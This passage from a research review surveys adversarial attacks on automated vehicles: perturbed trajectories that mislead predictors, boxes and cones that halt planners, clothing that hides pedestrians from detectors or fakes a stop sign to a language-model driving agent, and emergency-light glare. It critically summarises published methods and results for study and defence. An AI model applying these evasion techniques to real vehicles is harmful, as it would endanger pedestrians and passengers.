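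| Effect of the attack on Apolloscape | One forecast | Six consecutive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in average displacement error | 239% | 142% |
| Average sideways deviation | 2.49 m | 0.95 m |
| Average deviation along the road | 6.31 m | 1.55 m |
| Deviations of more than half a lane | 53.6% | 22% |

Sustaining the error is harder because successive forecasts share most of their input. The newest position in one forecast becomes the second newest in the next, and the attacker can no longer change it. In the opening example, a car that kept drifting at 0.4 metres per second would move 1.2 metres in three seconds and break the 1-metre limit. It has to turn back before then, which shifts the forecast in the opposite direction.

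The attack still worked on about a fifth of the measures over three seconds, long enough to matter. Under the continuity rule in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the figures for six forecasts apply.

### Whether a real car could follow the path

nuScenes records each car's position only twice a second. Software that estimates acceleration from such widely spaced points can be badly wrong, and the highest apparent value in the dataset is above 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, objected that limits based on these statistics allow impossible driving. Their own method first reconstructs a smooth path between the recorded points. It then changes the car's steering and acceleration, and a simple model of vehicle motion works out where the car would go.

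A study reran the earlier attack on nuScenes driving data with two trajectory predictors, AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each with and without a map. Between 9 and 14 per cent of the attack's paths broke the limits of vehicle dynamics. When the paths were corrected to stay within those limits, the attack almost stopped working. For AgentFormer with a map, the average prediction error was 1.83 metres without an attack, 2.34 metres with the original attack and 1.88 metres with the corrected one.

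AdvDO's more careful search raised the same error to 3.39 metres without breaking the limits. So physically possible attacks exist, but they are harder to find than the 2022 results implied. Cao and colleagues report that prediction error rose by more than 50 per cent on general measures and by 37 per cent when they weighted each error by its influence on the vehicle's plan. Much of the effect came from changing the attacking car's current position and speed. When the attacker could alter only earlier states, AgentFormer's error reached just 2.23 metres. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) reduced such errors by training predictors on attacked trajectories.

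AdvDO then connected the predictor to two planners and simulated 150 scenes in which the vehicle replanned every half second. A planner that followed fixed rules collided in 12 scenes. One that continually optimised its path collided in 7 and left the road in 23. When the vehicle followed a single six-second plan instead, collisions rose to 26 for the rule-based planner and 10 for the optimising one, so replanning prevented some collisions.

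These counts probably overstate the risk on a real road. The other cars only replayed recorded movements, so a car behind would drive into an automated vehicle that stopped suddenly, even where a real driver would have braked. The attacker also knew the predictor's parameters and how all the other road users were about to move. Knowing those movements made little difference in a test on Apolloscape, where Zhang and colleagues replaced them with forecasts and still obtained 95 per cent of the error.

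If an attacking car swings towards the next lane and then enters it, the predictor was right to forecast a lane change. *AdvDO* and the earlier attack constrain the path that the predictor has already seen, but constrain the car's later path less. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) therefore constrains both, so that the car behaves consistently before and after the forecast. Otherwise, what is measured as prediction error may partly reflect a change in what the car was doing.

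### Attacks that need only a yes or no

A review, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), criticises much of this research for still assuming white-box access, although most companies keep their models closed. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs much less information. It only tests whether a given path misleads the predictor by more than a chosen amount. The method starts with a large random change to the path that passes this test, then moves step by step back towards the original path, keeping only the steps that still pass. The result is a small change that is only just enough for the attack to work.

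Tests of the method on nuScenes and Apolloscape used up to 1,000 queries per scene. An attack counted as a success if it shifted the forecast by at least 2 metres sideways or 3 metres along the road, with a path that a vehicle could follow. Success rates ranged from 41 to 81 per cent, with average changes to the path of no more than 0.45 metres. In separate tests that aimed only to make forecasts worse, the average error rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value.

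The lowest success rate, 41 per cent, was against a version of Trajectron++ that used a map. The rate was 78 per cent against the same predictor on the same dataset without a map. A map shows where the lanes go, so a forecast depends less on the car's last few positions. The 2022 study found a similar benefit from using a map.

On a road, such an attacker would have less access to the predictor than the term "black-box" suggests. The predictor's forecast stays inside the vehicle, so somebody driving alongside sees only whether it brakes. They also can't repeat the same traffic scene 1,000 times. In practice an attacker would need a copy of the predictor, or a substitute similar enough for the attack to transfer. Results on transfer are mixed. In the 2022 tests, paths designed for other predictors produced only about 16 per cent of their original error on Trajectron++, compared with more than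 60 per cent on a simpler model.

None of these three teams drove a real car along an adversarial path. The car would have to follow a calculated line to within a few tens of centimetres in moving traffic, probably under computer control, beside a vehicle that might slow down or change lanes first. Cutting in front of an automated vehicle is an easier way to make it brake.

### Harmless objects that stop a vehicle

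Planning can fail even when the forecast is right. In a planning denial of service, a vehicle stops or abandons a necessary manoeuvre although its way is clear. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures by generating thousands of traffic situations and adding ordinary things to them, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other cars. They gave the planner the true position and size of each one, so detection errors could not cause the failures.

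A vehicle should stop for an obstacle in its lane, so the team first had to define needless stopping. They wrote rules based on ordinary driving. For example, the vehicle should keep going if every added object stays outside the lane and isn't about to enter it. Their software then moved the objects around within those rules and used the planner's own code to measure how close the planner was to stopping. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the same flaws in 24 hours.

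The researchers tested the planners in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware. They found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Of the nine, seven could stop a vehicle permanently, one could prevent a lane change needed to reach the vehicle's destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. They confirmed that the Apollo flaws were also in version 6.0.

Some of the flaws came from safety margins. A planner typically keeps a buffer between the vehicle and anything beside its path, so it treats the lane as blocked if

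gap between objects < vehicle width + 2 × buffer

The planner requires a gap of 4.1 metres for a vehicle 2.1 metres wide with a 1-metre buffer on each side, which is wider than many lanes. Two boxes on opposite sides of the road can therefore block a lane without touching it. In simulation, an Autoware vehicle stopped about 10 metres short of such boxes and was still there half an hour later, and nothing in the code would have made it move again.

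Other flaws came from crude assumptions about what people intend. At a junction with four stop signs, where vehicles proceed in order of arrival, Apollo counted bicycles parked off the road as waiting traffic, so it kept waiting for them to go first. A car following closely behind could also stop Apollo from changing lanes, because the planner treated that car as already in the target lane.

The evidence is stronger than for adversarial driving, because the manipulation needed only ordinary objects and the team ran complete driving software in the simulator. They also drove a test car by hand past real objects beside a marked lane and gave the recorded LiDAR data to Autoware, whose planner produced a decision to stop in every frame. This test was not closed-loop, because Autoware was not controlling the car.

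Eight of the nine flaws came from excessive caution, and only one looked like a programming mistake. The eight are hard to fix for that reason. A smaller buffer would get the vehicle past the boxes, but it would also bring the vehicle closer to a person standing in the same place. Wan and colleagues suggest shrinking the buffer as the vehicle slows, which is what human drivers do in narrow gaps, but they did not build or test this.

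It is unclear how much of this applies to current robotaxis, because companies have since adopted learned planners, which Wan and colleagues regarded as experimental when they wrote. A learned planner may not contain the thresholds that the team exploited, but it may learn to be overly cautious from its training. Wan and colleagues cite a video in which traffic cones delayed a Waymo vehicle for more than ten minutes without blocking the road. Remote staff intervened twice and made things worse. Wan and colleagues suspect the planner because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, but Waymo published no official cause.

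### The crossing game

Pedestrians can exploit a vehicle's caution simply by walking in front of it, without boxes, calculated movements or patterned clothing. Millard-Ball (2018) analysed this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If neither does, both suffer the worst outcome. A pedestrian and a driver at a crossing without traffic lights are in a similar position, although the pedestrian has much more to lose.

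In simplified form, a pedestrian steps out when

benefit of crossing now > chance that the vehicle does not yield × cost of being hit

The more reliably a vehicle yields, the more reason pedestrians have to step out in front of it. Suppose that crossing now saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that they would wait a million seconds, or about 12 days, to avoid being hit. If one driver in 10,000 fails to yield, stepping out carries an expected loss of 100 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. If an automated vehicle fails to yield only once in a million encounters, the expected loss is one second, so the pedestrian crosses.

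Pedestrians decide whether to step out according to how likely they think the car is to stop. A human driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, and that possibility keeps people on the pavement. According to *Driving Change*, a feature from his university, UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball found that pedestrians can step out in front of a self-driving car and expect it to yield, because they know it will be sober, attentive and law-abiding. He expected that city districts might become friendlier to people on foot, and that automated vehicles might spread slowly because they would make poor progress in town. In an earlier post, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he had imagined the centres of Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

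The argument depends on conditions that many streets don't meet. The pedestrian has to recognise the vehicle as automated, and every other vehicle in their path has to stop as reliably. On a two-lane road, a robotaxi that stops in one lane doesn't protect the pedestrian from a human driver in the other.

### What people have done so far

Surveys support the prediction. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on how pedestrians respond to convoys of automated lorries, summarises an Australian questionnaire of 493 people. They reported a greater intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, and considered it less risky. In a Chinese survey of 589 people who watched videos of traffic, those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross, although higher speeds and shorter gaps made people wait. Both surveys measured what people said they would do rather than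 how they behaved around real vehicles.

The clearest early sign that people exploit automated vehicles comes from human drivers. Wan and colleagues cite statements from Waymo, Volvo and Uber that people had "bullied" their test vehicles. Waymo's cars, for instance, had trouble pulling away from stop signs because drivers took advantage of their hesitation. These are the companies' own accounts, without a count of how often this happened.

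Some people have obstructed robotaxis for reasons other than saving time. In July 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to expanding robotaxi services in San Francisco, put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone. In 2024, two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited.

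A vehicle that refuses to drive with an object on its bonnet, or with a person in front of it, is behaving sensibly. Wan and colleagues do not count an obstacle placed directly in a vehicle's path as a flaw in its planner. But a human driver could get out and remove the cone, while a driverless car has to wait for help, so a harmless act takes it out of service for much longer. Millard-Ball's inequality also fits these cases poorly, because the activists meant to stop the car and delay it, which a jaywalker does only by accident.

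*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the only experiment here that put people in front of a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. The vehicle sometimes did not yield, so the experiment tested the proposed remedy, but three emergency stops during the trials also bear on Millard-Ball's prediction. A safety operator on board could cut the power at any moment, so the pedestrians involved knew that the vehicle would not be allowed to hit them. They said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that protection.

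Millard-Ball expected people to behave this way, but three incidents in a laboratory setting are weak evidence. A direct test would count how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same crossing, before and after they become familiar with robotaxis.

### Vehicles that negotiate

The usual reply is that a vehicle need not yield every time. Rearranging the inequality shows how often it would have to carry on to deter a pedestrian:

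chance of not yielding > benefit of crossing now ÷ cost of being hit

With the figures used earlier, that is one encounter in 100,000. The vehicle doesn't need to be aggressive, only slightly unreliable.

Soni and Fox used a model called Sequential Chicken to build this into a vehicle. The model divides the approach into short turns, and in each turn the vehicle and the pedestrian both choose to go fast or slow. The game-theoretic solution gives each choice a probability. As the two get closer, each becomes more likely to yield, but never certain to. Every half second, the vehicle recalculated these probabilities and used them to choose at random between keeping its speed and halving it.

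Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the recorded moments of conflict, and the vehicle in 43 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to who would go first on a street, because the experimenters started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after a pedestrian won and farther away after a pedestrian lost, which pushed the results towards an even split. The team also did not test a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so the experiment does not show that negotiation reduces exploitation.

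The experiment does show that people respond to a vehicle that might not stop. Almost nobody had yielded 4 metres from the collision point, but almost everybody had by the time they were close to it, and the model matched this pattern well. In the best match, however, a collision was only as bad for the pedestrian as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding an uncomfortably close approach more than an injury. That is plausible, because the vehicle could not exceed 0.2 metres per second (about 0.7 km/h) and the instructions made people walk at less than a third of their normal pace.

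A fleet that failed to yield in one of every 100,000 such encounters would hit ten people per million encounters if everyone stepped out. No company could defend designing a vehicle to do that. Soni and Fox propose replacing the threat of a collision with a more frequent and much milder one, in which the vehicle comes close enough to make people uncomfortable. But a vehicle that deliberately comes close has less room to correct its own mistakes and less time to react if somebody trips. In the experiment, the software also had to hide pedestrians from the ordinary obstacle-avoidance system, which would otherwise have steered around them or stopped. That left the operator's power switch as the only way to prevent a collision.

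*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo cars that used to give way to everybody had become assertive, including towards pedestrians. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes a Waymo that crept forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. The company says that assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable.

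Pedestrians who aren't trying to exploit the vehicles may lose out. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* summarises a test by Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post*, who in one week recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a person will cross. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, Waymo also said that a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't. Fowler's count comes from one person, mostly on his own street, and doesn't show whether the cars misjudged his intention or were driving assertively.

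Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fowler that the cars should stop conspicuously for anyone standing on a marked crossing, which might encourage human drivers to do the same. This would give pedestrians on marked crossings the reliable yielding that Millard-Ball described, and robotaxi companies would have to accept the resulting delays.

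## Can pedestrians make a vehicle misread them?

A pedestrian who steps out and expects a robotaxi to yield relies on it to see them correctly. The vehicle may fail to detect the person, classify them as something else, or recognise them but wrongly predict whether they will cross. It may hit a person it fails to detect, but it will probably stop if it mistakes them for a stop sign.

### Clothing that hides its wearer

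A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each person, gives each box a confidence score and discards those below a threshold, typically around 0.5. One remaining box is enough to detect the person, so a pattern that hides its wearer has to push every box's score below the threshold. Designers therefore look for the pattern that minimizes the highest "person" score, averaged over many frames and viewing conditions.

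The pattern contains shapes and colours that the network has learned to treat as evidence that no person is present. If that evidence is strong enough, it outweighs the visible head and legs. A detector can partly compensate for an attack on its confidence score alone, so Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, also try to displace the bounding boxes and disrupt the step that removes duplicates.

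Early patterns of this type were on rigid cardboard, which a person held in front of the body. Cloth is harder to use because it folds as the wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed the earlier cardboard pattern on a T-shirt and found that it hid the wearer from the detector YOLOv2 in only 18 per cent of video frames. They then filmed people walking in a shirt with a checkerboard print, measured how the squares shifted, and designed a new pattern to work despite those shifts. The new shirt hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 57 per cent of frames and from a second detector, Faster R-CNN, in 47 per cent. For a version designed without the fold measurements, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent respectively.

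The shirt worked well up to 4 metres from the camera and up to 20 degrees from straight on. At 30 degrees, part of the pattern was out of sight and success fell sharply. Sitting also hid part of the pattern, so the shirt succeeded in 32 per cent of frames when the wearer sat and 63 per cent when the wearer ran on the spot. In digital tests, a pattern designed for one detector fooled the other only 10 to 13 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues counted any detection with a score below 0.7 as a miss, so a vehicle that acts on less certain detections would have been harder to fool.

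Distance matters because the pattern shrinks in the image:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pattern 40 centimetres wide spans 100 pixels at 4 metres but 13 at 30 metres. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. By the time the car is close enough for the 2019 shirt to work well, the wearer has been in clear view of its camera for several seconds and the car should already be braking.

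### Whole outfits

Newer designs cover both shirt and trousers, so the camera sees more of the pattern from more directions. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed two people turning around in these outfits. The detector Faster R-CNN, with no defence added, missed them in 96 per cent of frames. When they faced the camera or walked directly away from it, the miss rate averaged 99 per cent across the distances tested. Most of the detectors with defences did better when the wearer stood side-on, probably because less of the pattern was visible, and many also did better at longer range.

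In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built a camouflage pattern from small tiles and tested it on rendered people in front of street scenes from nuScenes. The table gives the percentage of people the detector missed, with random camouflage for comparison.

| Distance | Optimised camouflage | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9 | 16.8 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4 | 24.0 |
| 6 m | 93.0 | 30.1 |
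| 7.5 m | 71.8 | 30.1 |
| 9 m | 60.8 | 32.2 |

The optimised pattern's advantage over random camouflage drops from 79 percentage points at 3 metres to 29 at 9 metres. At 9 metres, the detector misses nearly a third of people in random camouflage, so the headline success rate of 60.8 per cent overstates the effect of the optimisation. Wang and colleagues also made the clothes and report success rates above 90 per cent at most viewing angles in physical tests.

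A clothing pattern that hides its wearer from a detector in selected video frames may fail in the frames between them as the wearer walks. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore optimised patterns over entire walking sequences, giving most weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident. They report reliable concealment in indoor and outdoor recordings. But they designed the clothes for a camera 4 metres away that points down at an angle of 40 to 70 degrees, as a surveillance camera might. A car's camera is almost level and has to detect people from much farther away.

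An attacker is also unlikely to know which detector a passing vehicle uses. Zhu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, note that patches made for one model usually transfer poorly to others, so they optimise theirs against several models at once. The tiled camouflage transferred fairly well between related detectors. A version made for YOLOv8 succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time against YOLOv5 and 63.2 per cent against the newer YOLO26. In the benchmark *PADetBench* (2024), success rates were much lower, typically below 20 per cent for attacks on person detection, although some attacks on vehicle detection exceeded 70 per cent. Newer designs and more favourable tests may each explain part of the gap.

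### When a miss is not a miss

Many of these tests count an attack as successful if no predicted box overlaps the person's true box by more than half. A box around only the upper half of the body does not overlap enough, so the person counts as hidden. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that a vehicle would still slow down or stop for this pedestrian. The same problem arises when a pattern splits one detection into several small boxes.

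Cao and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches them at all. Their own patches, designed for this rule, reached success rates of at most 52 per cent on unfamiliar detectors and 54 per cent on unfamiliar datasets. The rule is more lenient with crowds, because an image counts as a success if the detector misses any one person in it. They also found that patches developed on small images perform poorly on high-resolution driving images, where each pedestrian takes up less of the picture.

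A printed pattern doesn't change the wearer's shape or distance, so it should have little effect on LiDAR or radar. Adding a thermal camera offers less protection. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that carry separate patterns for visible light and heat. Five volunteers tested them in groups of two to four, and the clothes evaded several detectors that combine both kinds of image.

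These results come from testing models alone at close range. The longest distance in the tiled-camouflage tests was 9 metres, shorter than the 10-metre stopping distance in the example above. The danger would be greater if a person in such clothes stepped out from behind a parked van, because the vehicle would have no earlier track of them.

### Two pedestrians and a stop sign

Clothing can also make software detect an object that isn't there. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a printed T-shirt could make an automated vehicle stop for a non-existent stop sign. They altered a picture of a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and shape, so that the object detector YOLOv5 would detect a stop sign. In digital tests this worked 32.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for the unaltered picture.

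They then tested the shirts in the CARLA simulator on SimLingo, a driving agent that uses a language model to interpret camera images and choose its actions. They chose it from 27 agents because it was the only one that both stopped for stop signs and kept driving when there were none. The attack would therefore have been less likely to work on the other 26.

The team ran the tests at a junction where it had removed the stop sign. Either one pedestrian wore the whole picture, or two pedestrians each wore half of an enlarged version that lined up from the camera's viewpoint. The pedestrians either stood still or moved along the pavement at roughly the vehicle's speed. A run counted as a success if the vehicle stopped completely while the agent's output indicated a stop sign rather than a pedestrian.

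| Clothing | One person, still or moving | Two people, still | Two people, moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary T-shirts | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Unaltered flower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Altered flower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The figures in the first column apply separately to standing and moving pedestrians, with 10 runs of each.

One shirt was not enough because the picture on it looked too small from a distance. A pattern half as wide as a stop sign looks as large at 10 metres as the sign does at 20. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second reaches that point one second later, with less road left to respond. The team confirmed that size mattered by enlarging the simulated pedestrian until the picture was as big as a stop sign, and the attack then worked. Using two people made the picture larger while keeping the pedestrians a normal size.

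With two people in altered shirts, the vehicle stopped only when they moved, even though the agent reported a stop sign less often in those tests, an average of 22.3 times per run compared with 25.8 when they stood still. A plausible explanation is that movement kept the picture in view for longer, so the vehicle received repeated cues to slow down before the junction and a few more reports of a stop sign could bring it to a halt. The number of reports alone doesn't support this, but their timing may have mattered more. The agent also reported pedestrians less often when they moved, 1.6 times per run instead of 8.3.

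The results are stronger evidence that movement matters than that the altered pattern does. If movement made no difference, the probability of a gap as large as the 5 stops against 0 seen with the altered shirts would be about 3 per cent by Fisher's exact test. If the alteration made no difference, the probability of a gap as large as the one between 5 stops with the altered flower and 3 with the plain one would be about 65 per cent. Each half of the picture also produced the same number of stops with or without the alteration, 3 for the left half and 2 for the right. The alteration clearly worked on YOLOv5, but these runs don't show that it worked better than an ordinary red flower against SimLingo.

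The choice of junction may also have helped. The agent reported a stop sign about six times per run even with no pedestrians present and the sign gone. A report during a stop therefore doesn't prove that a shirt caused the stop, and the one stop with ordinary T-shirts shows that the measure could count unrelated stops. A stretch of road without a junction would have been a harder test.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call the attack highly deployable in practice, which goes beyond their evidence. They tested one agent at one simulated junction, and their software set the pedestrians' speed directly from the vehicle's. Real people would have to judge that speed and keep their shirts aligned as they moved, in traffic slow enough for them to keep up. Real cloth also folds, and the success rate in the 2019 T-shirt experiment fell from 74 per cent in digital tests to 57 per cent in physical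 ones. The simulation shows that a mistaken label can change how a vehicle drives, though the result was an unnecessary stop rather than a collision.

The same paper describes a more dangerous 2023 attack by Tong Wang and others, also in CARLA, in which patterned clothing made a different driving agent speed up and hit a stationary pedestrian. The pedestrian stood in the middle of the road facing the car, so the pattern was unusually large and steady in the image.

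### Will this person cross?

A vehicle can detect a pedestrian correctly and still be wrong about what they will do. Somebody standing at the kerb has no speed, so a constant-velocity forecast leaves them there. A crossing-intention model uses other cues to estimate whether they are about to step out. In general form,

probability of crossing = g(B, A, S, V)

where B is the sequence of bounding boxes around the person, A describes their posture and head direction, S describes the surroundings and V is the vehicle's own speed. Individual models use different combinations of these inputs.

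A separate network can capture posture by marking the positions of the pedestrian's joints, which lets the model learn that a forward lean or a raised foot often comes before a step. The eyes are too small to read at 30 metres, so the model usually has to use head direction instead of gaze. Head direction is ambiguous, because a person who looks at the car may be checking that it is safe to cross or waiting for the car to pass. The bounding boxes around the pedestrian show motion, but they also shift and grow as the vehicle moves. The vehicle's speed helps the model separate the pedestrian's motion from its own.

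*Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a person's unobserved wish to cross from visible actions such as walking or standing. Its model predicts the person's next actions and uses them to estimate that wish. *PIP-Net* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) reports predictions up to four seconds ahead. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 40 metres in that time, which is enough distance to brake gently.

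The vehicle's own speed may also mislead the model. In recordings of human driving, the driver often slows down because somebody is about to cross, so a model can learn to predict a crossing from the braking. An automated vehicle that relied on such a model might not predict that a person will cross until the vehicle has already begun to slow for that person.

Researchers have altered the inputs of models that predict pedestrians' intentions, though mostly to imitate ordinary errors. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as the researchers added more noise to the bounding boxes, and fell significantly when part of the motion history was missing and the model did not reconstruct it. Predictions were also less accurate for people with smaller boxes, who are generally farther from the vehicle and for whom an early warning would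 be most useful.

Deliberate alterations appear in research on the related task of forecasting a pedestrian's path. *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (2021) looks for a small change R to a person's observed positions such that

distance between two people in the forecast < γ, with no position moved by more than ε

where γ is the distance that counts as a collision and ε is the limit on the change. The model then predicts that two people will walk into each other. In an example from *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), an altered track moved the forecast by more than 2 metres. For a pedestrian standing a metre back from the kerb, an error of that size could put the forecast a metre into the road. Ordinary errors from a detection and tracking model also caused a large deviation in nuScenes data, so a forecast can go badly wrong without an attacker.

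Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *TrajRS* that informal defences for such predictors often fail against more sophisticated attacks, and instead try to prove limits on how far a forecast can move. All these results come from changing the model's input data. There appears to be no published physical test in which people used clothing, posture or gaze to mislead a crossing-intention model. Someone who leans towards the road and then stays put might well mislead such a model, but would probably mislead a careful human driver too.

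### Whom detectors miss without an attack

Even in ordinary clothes, some people are harder to detect than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found them significantly worse at detecting children than adults. This is probably partly because children are smaller. A 1.1-metre child 20 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult about 33 metres away, so the detector has less detail to work with. Children are also less predictable near roads, which makes late detection more serious.

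The same tests found significant differences in detection between men and women at night. Overall, people with lighter and darker skin were detected about equally well, but an overall result can hide differences in particular conditions, such as poor light. The tests compared detection by gender, age and skin tone. They did not measure it for wheelchair users, whose seated outline differs from most pedestrians'.

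*A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) shows that a detector's confidence also depends on the ambient light and on a person's distance, angle and height relative to the camera. It identifies places in street scenes where detection was consistently weak. A pedestrian could make detection less likely by following a path through these places, without special clothing. The cameras were fixed, however, and a weak spot is less likely to last when the camera is on a moving vehicle, because the viewpoint keeps changing.

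None of these measurements applies directly to a robotaxi. The fairness tests used research detectors, and a deployed vehicle may have better training data, several cameras and a LiDAR that works in the dark. These could narrow the differences, but only tests of the complete system, with results for each group, would show by how much.

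## Can lights, signs, gestures and written words mislead a vehicle?

Road users also signal what they are about to do or what they want others to do. A driver switches on an indicator before changing lanes, and a police officer holds up a hand to stop traffic. These signals often come before any movement, so a vehicle that reads them has more time to react than one that waits for a road user's tracked movement to change. But they are easy to fake, because anyone can buy a flashing lamp or hold up a sign, and a vehicle usually cannot verify who is doing so.

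Most of these signals reach the vehicle only through its cameras. Comparing sensors can expose a phantom car, but it does little to expose a false signal from a real car, because LiDAR and radar can't tell whether a lamp is lit. The vehicle can often check a signal better by watching what the other car does next.

### Brake lights and indicators

To read a car's lights, software typically crops the car from successive camera frames and passes the cropped images to a network trained to recognise the state of each lamp. Brake lights brighten together and stay on. An indicator flashes once or twice a second, so the software needs about a second of video to tell it from a steady lamp or a reflection. If a parked van hides one side of a car, the car's hazard lights look like an indicator.

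Drivers forget to signal and forget to cancel, so an indicator can only be evidence of a lane change. Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is:

P(change | indicator) = P(indicator | change) × P(change) ÷ P(indicator)

Suppose 2 per cent of nearby cars change lanes in the next few seconds, 70 per cent of those signal first, and 1 per cent of the others have an indicator on by mistake. Then 2.38 per cent of cars have an indicator on (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98), and 59 per cent of those change lanes. A false indicator would therefore raise the estimated chance of a lane change from 2 to 59 per cent, even if the car hasn't moved sideways. The estimate should fall again if the car stays in its lane.

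A driver can falsely signal braking by resting a foot lightly on the brake pedal. The following vehicle can check this signal reliably because its radar measures the leading car's speed directly. If the vehicle brakes at 2 metres per second squared for half a second before its software determines that the leading car isn't slowing, it loses only 1 metre per second of speed.

These estimates are based on how such systems usually work. There is no well-known published measurement of how a driving system responds to a false brake light or indicator, though a lesser-known one may exist.

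### Flashing emergency lights

An automated vehicle has to recognise police cars, ambulances and fire engines to give way to them. Cameras can detect the colour and flashing pattern of their lights, and some automated vehicles also detect sirens. But the lights can also make an emergency vehicle harder to detect.

Feldman, Shams and colleagues studied this effect in *PaniCar* (2025), after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They fitted ordinary cars with emergency lights bought online and filmed them with seven commercial driver-assistance cameras, including the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. They had no access to the driver-assistance software, so they ran the footage through four open-source detectors.

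In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 while the red and blue lights were off. Once the lights were flashing, the scores of three of the detectors, YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD, fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's score for the same car dropped from 0.98 to 0.03. Glare from the lamps had changed the colours the camera recorded on the car. With another camera, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate that a light sensor measured from the lamps.

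The size of the effect depended on the lamps. With a blue set, Faster R-CNN still detected the car in 90 per cent of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9. With a red and blue set, the detector's score fell below 0.4 in 20 per cent of frames. Darkness made the scores less stable. When the team filmed a car with flashing lights from five metres away, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. Both scores would pass a typical threshold of 0.5, so the car remained detectable in that test.

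Feldman and colleagues also report that three trackers failed to compensate for the lost detections. This is surprising, because a full cycle at 1.3 flashes a second lasts less than 0.8 seconds, and the tracker settings that Jia and colleagues describe keep an unmatched track for two seconds. But the comparison measured the confidence score over time, and that score can drop even while a tracker still stores the car's position. It is still unknown whether a planner would lose track of the car between flashes.

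An attacker could exploit the effect by flashing such lights near a parked car as a target vehicle approaches. The team describes this threat but did not test it on a moving vehicle. It also did not test the more obvious misuse, which is using fake emergency lights to make an automated vehicle pull over. Lens glare doesn't affect LiDAR or radar, so vehicles that rely on cameras alone are the most exposed.

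The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances. This is evidence of a problem but not of the researchers' explanation for it, and they warn that their findings may differ from what happened in the Tesla crashes.

The proposed remedy, Caracetamol, removes glare from each frame and runs a retrained detector on the result, while also keeping whatever the original detector finds in the unaltered frame. On videos of real emergency vehicles, the share of YOLOv3 detections with a confidence score above 0.5 rose from 51 to 100 per cent, although the share above 0.8 fell from 24 to 7 per cent. SSD improved much less, from 47 to 56 per cent above 0.5. The evaluation measures confidence in real cars but not false detections, which matter because Caracetamol keeps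 those of both detectors.

### Traffic-control gestures

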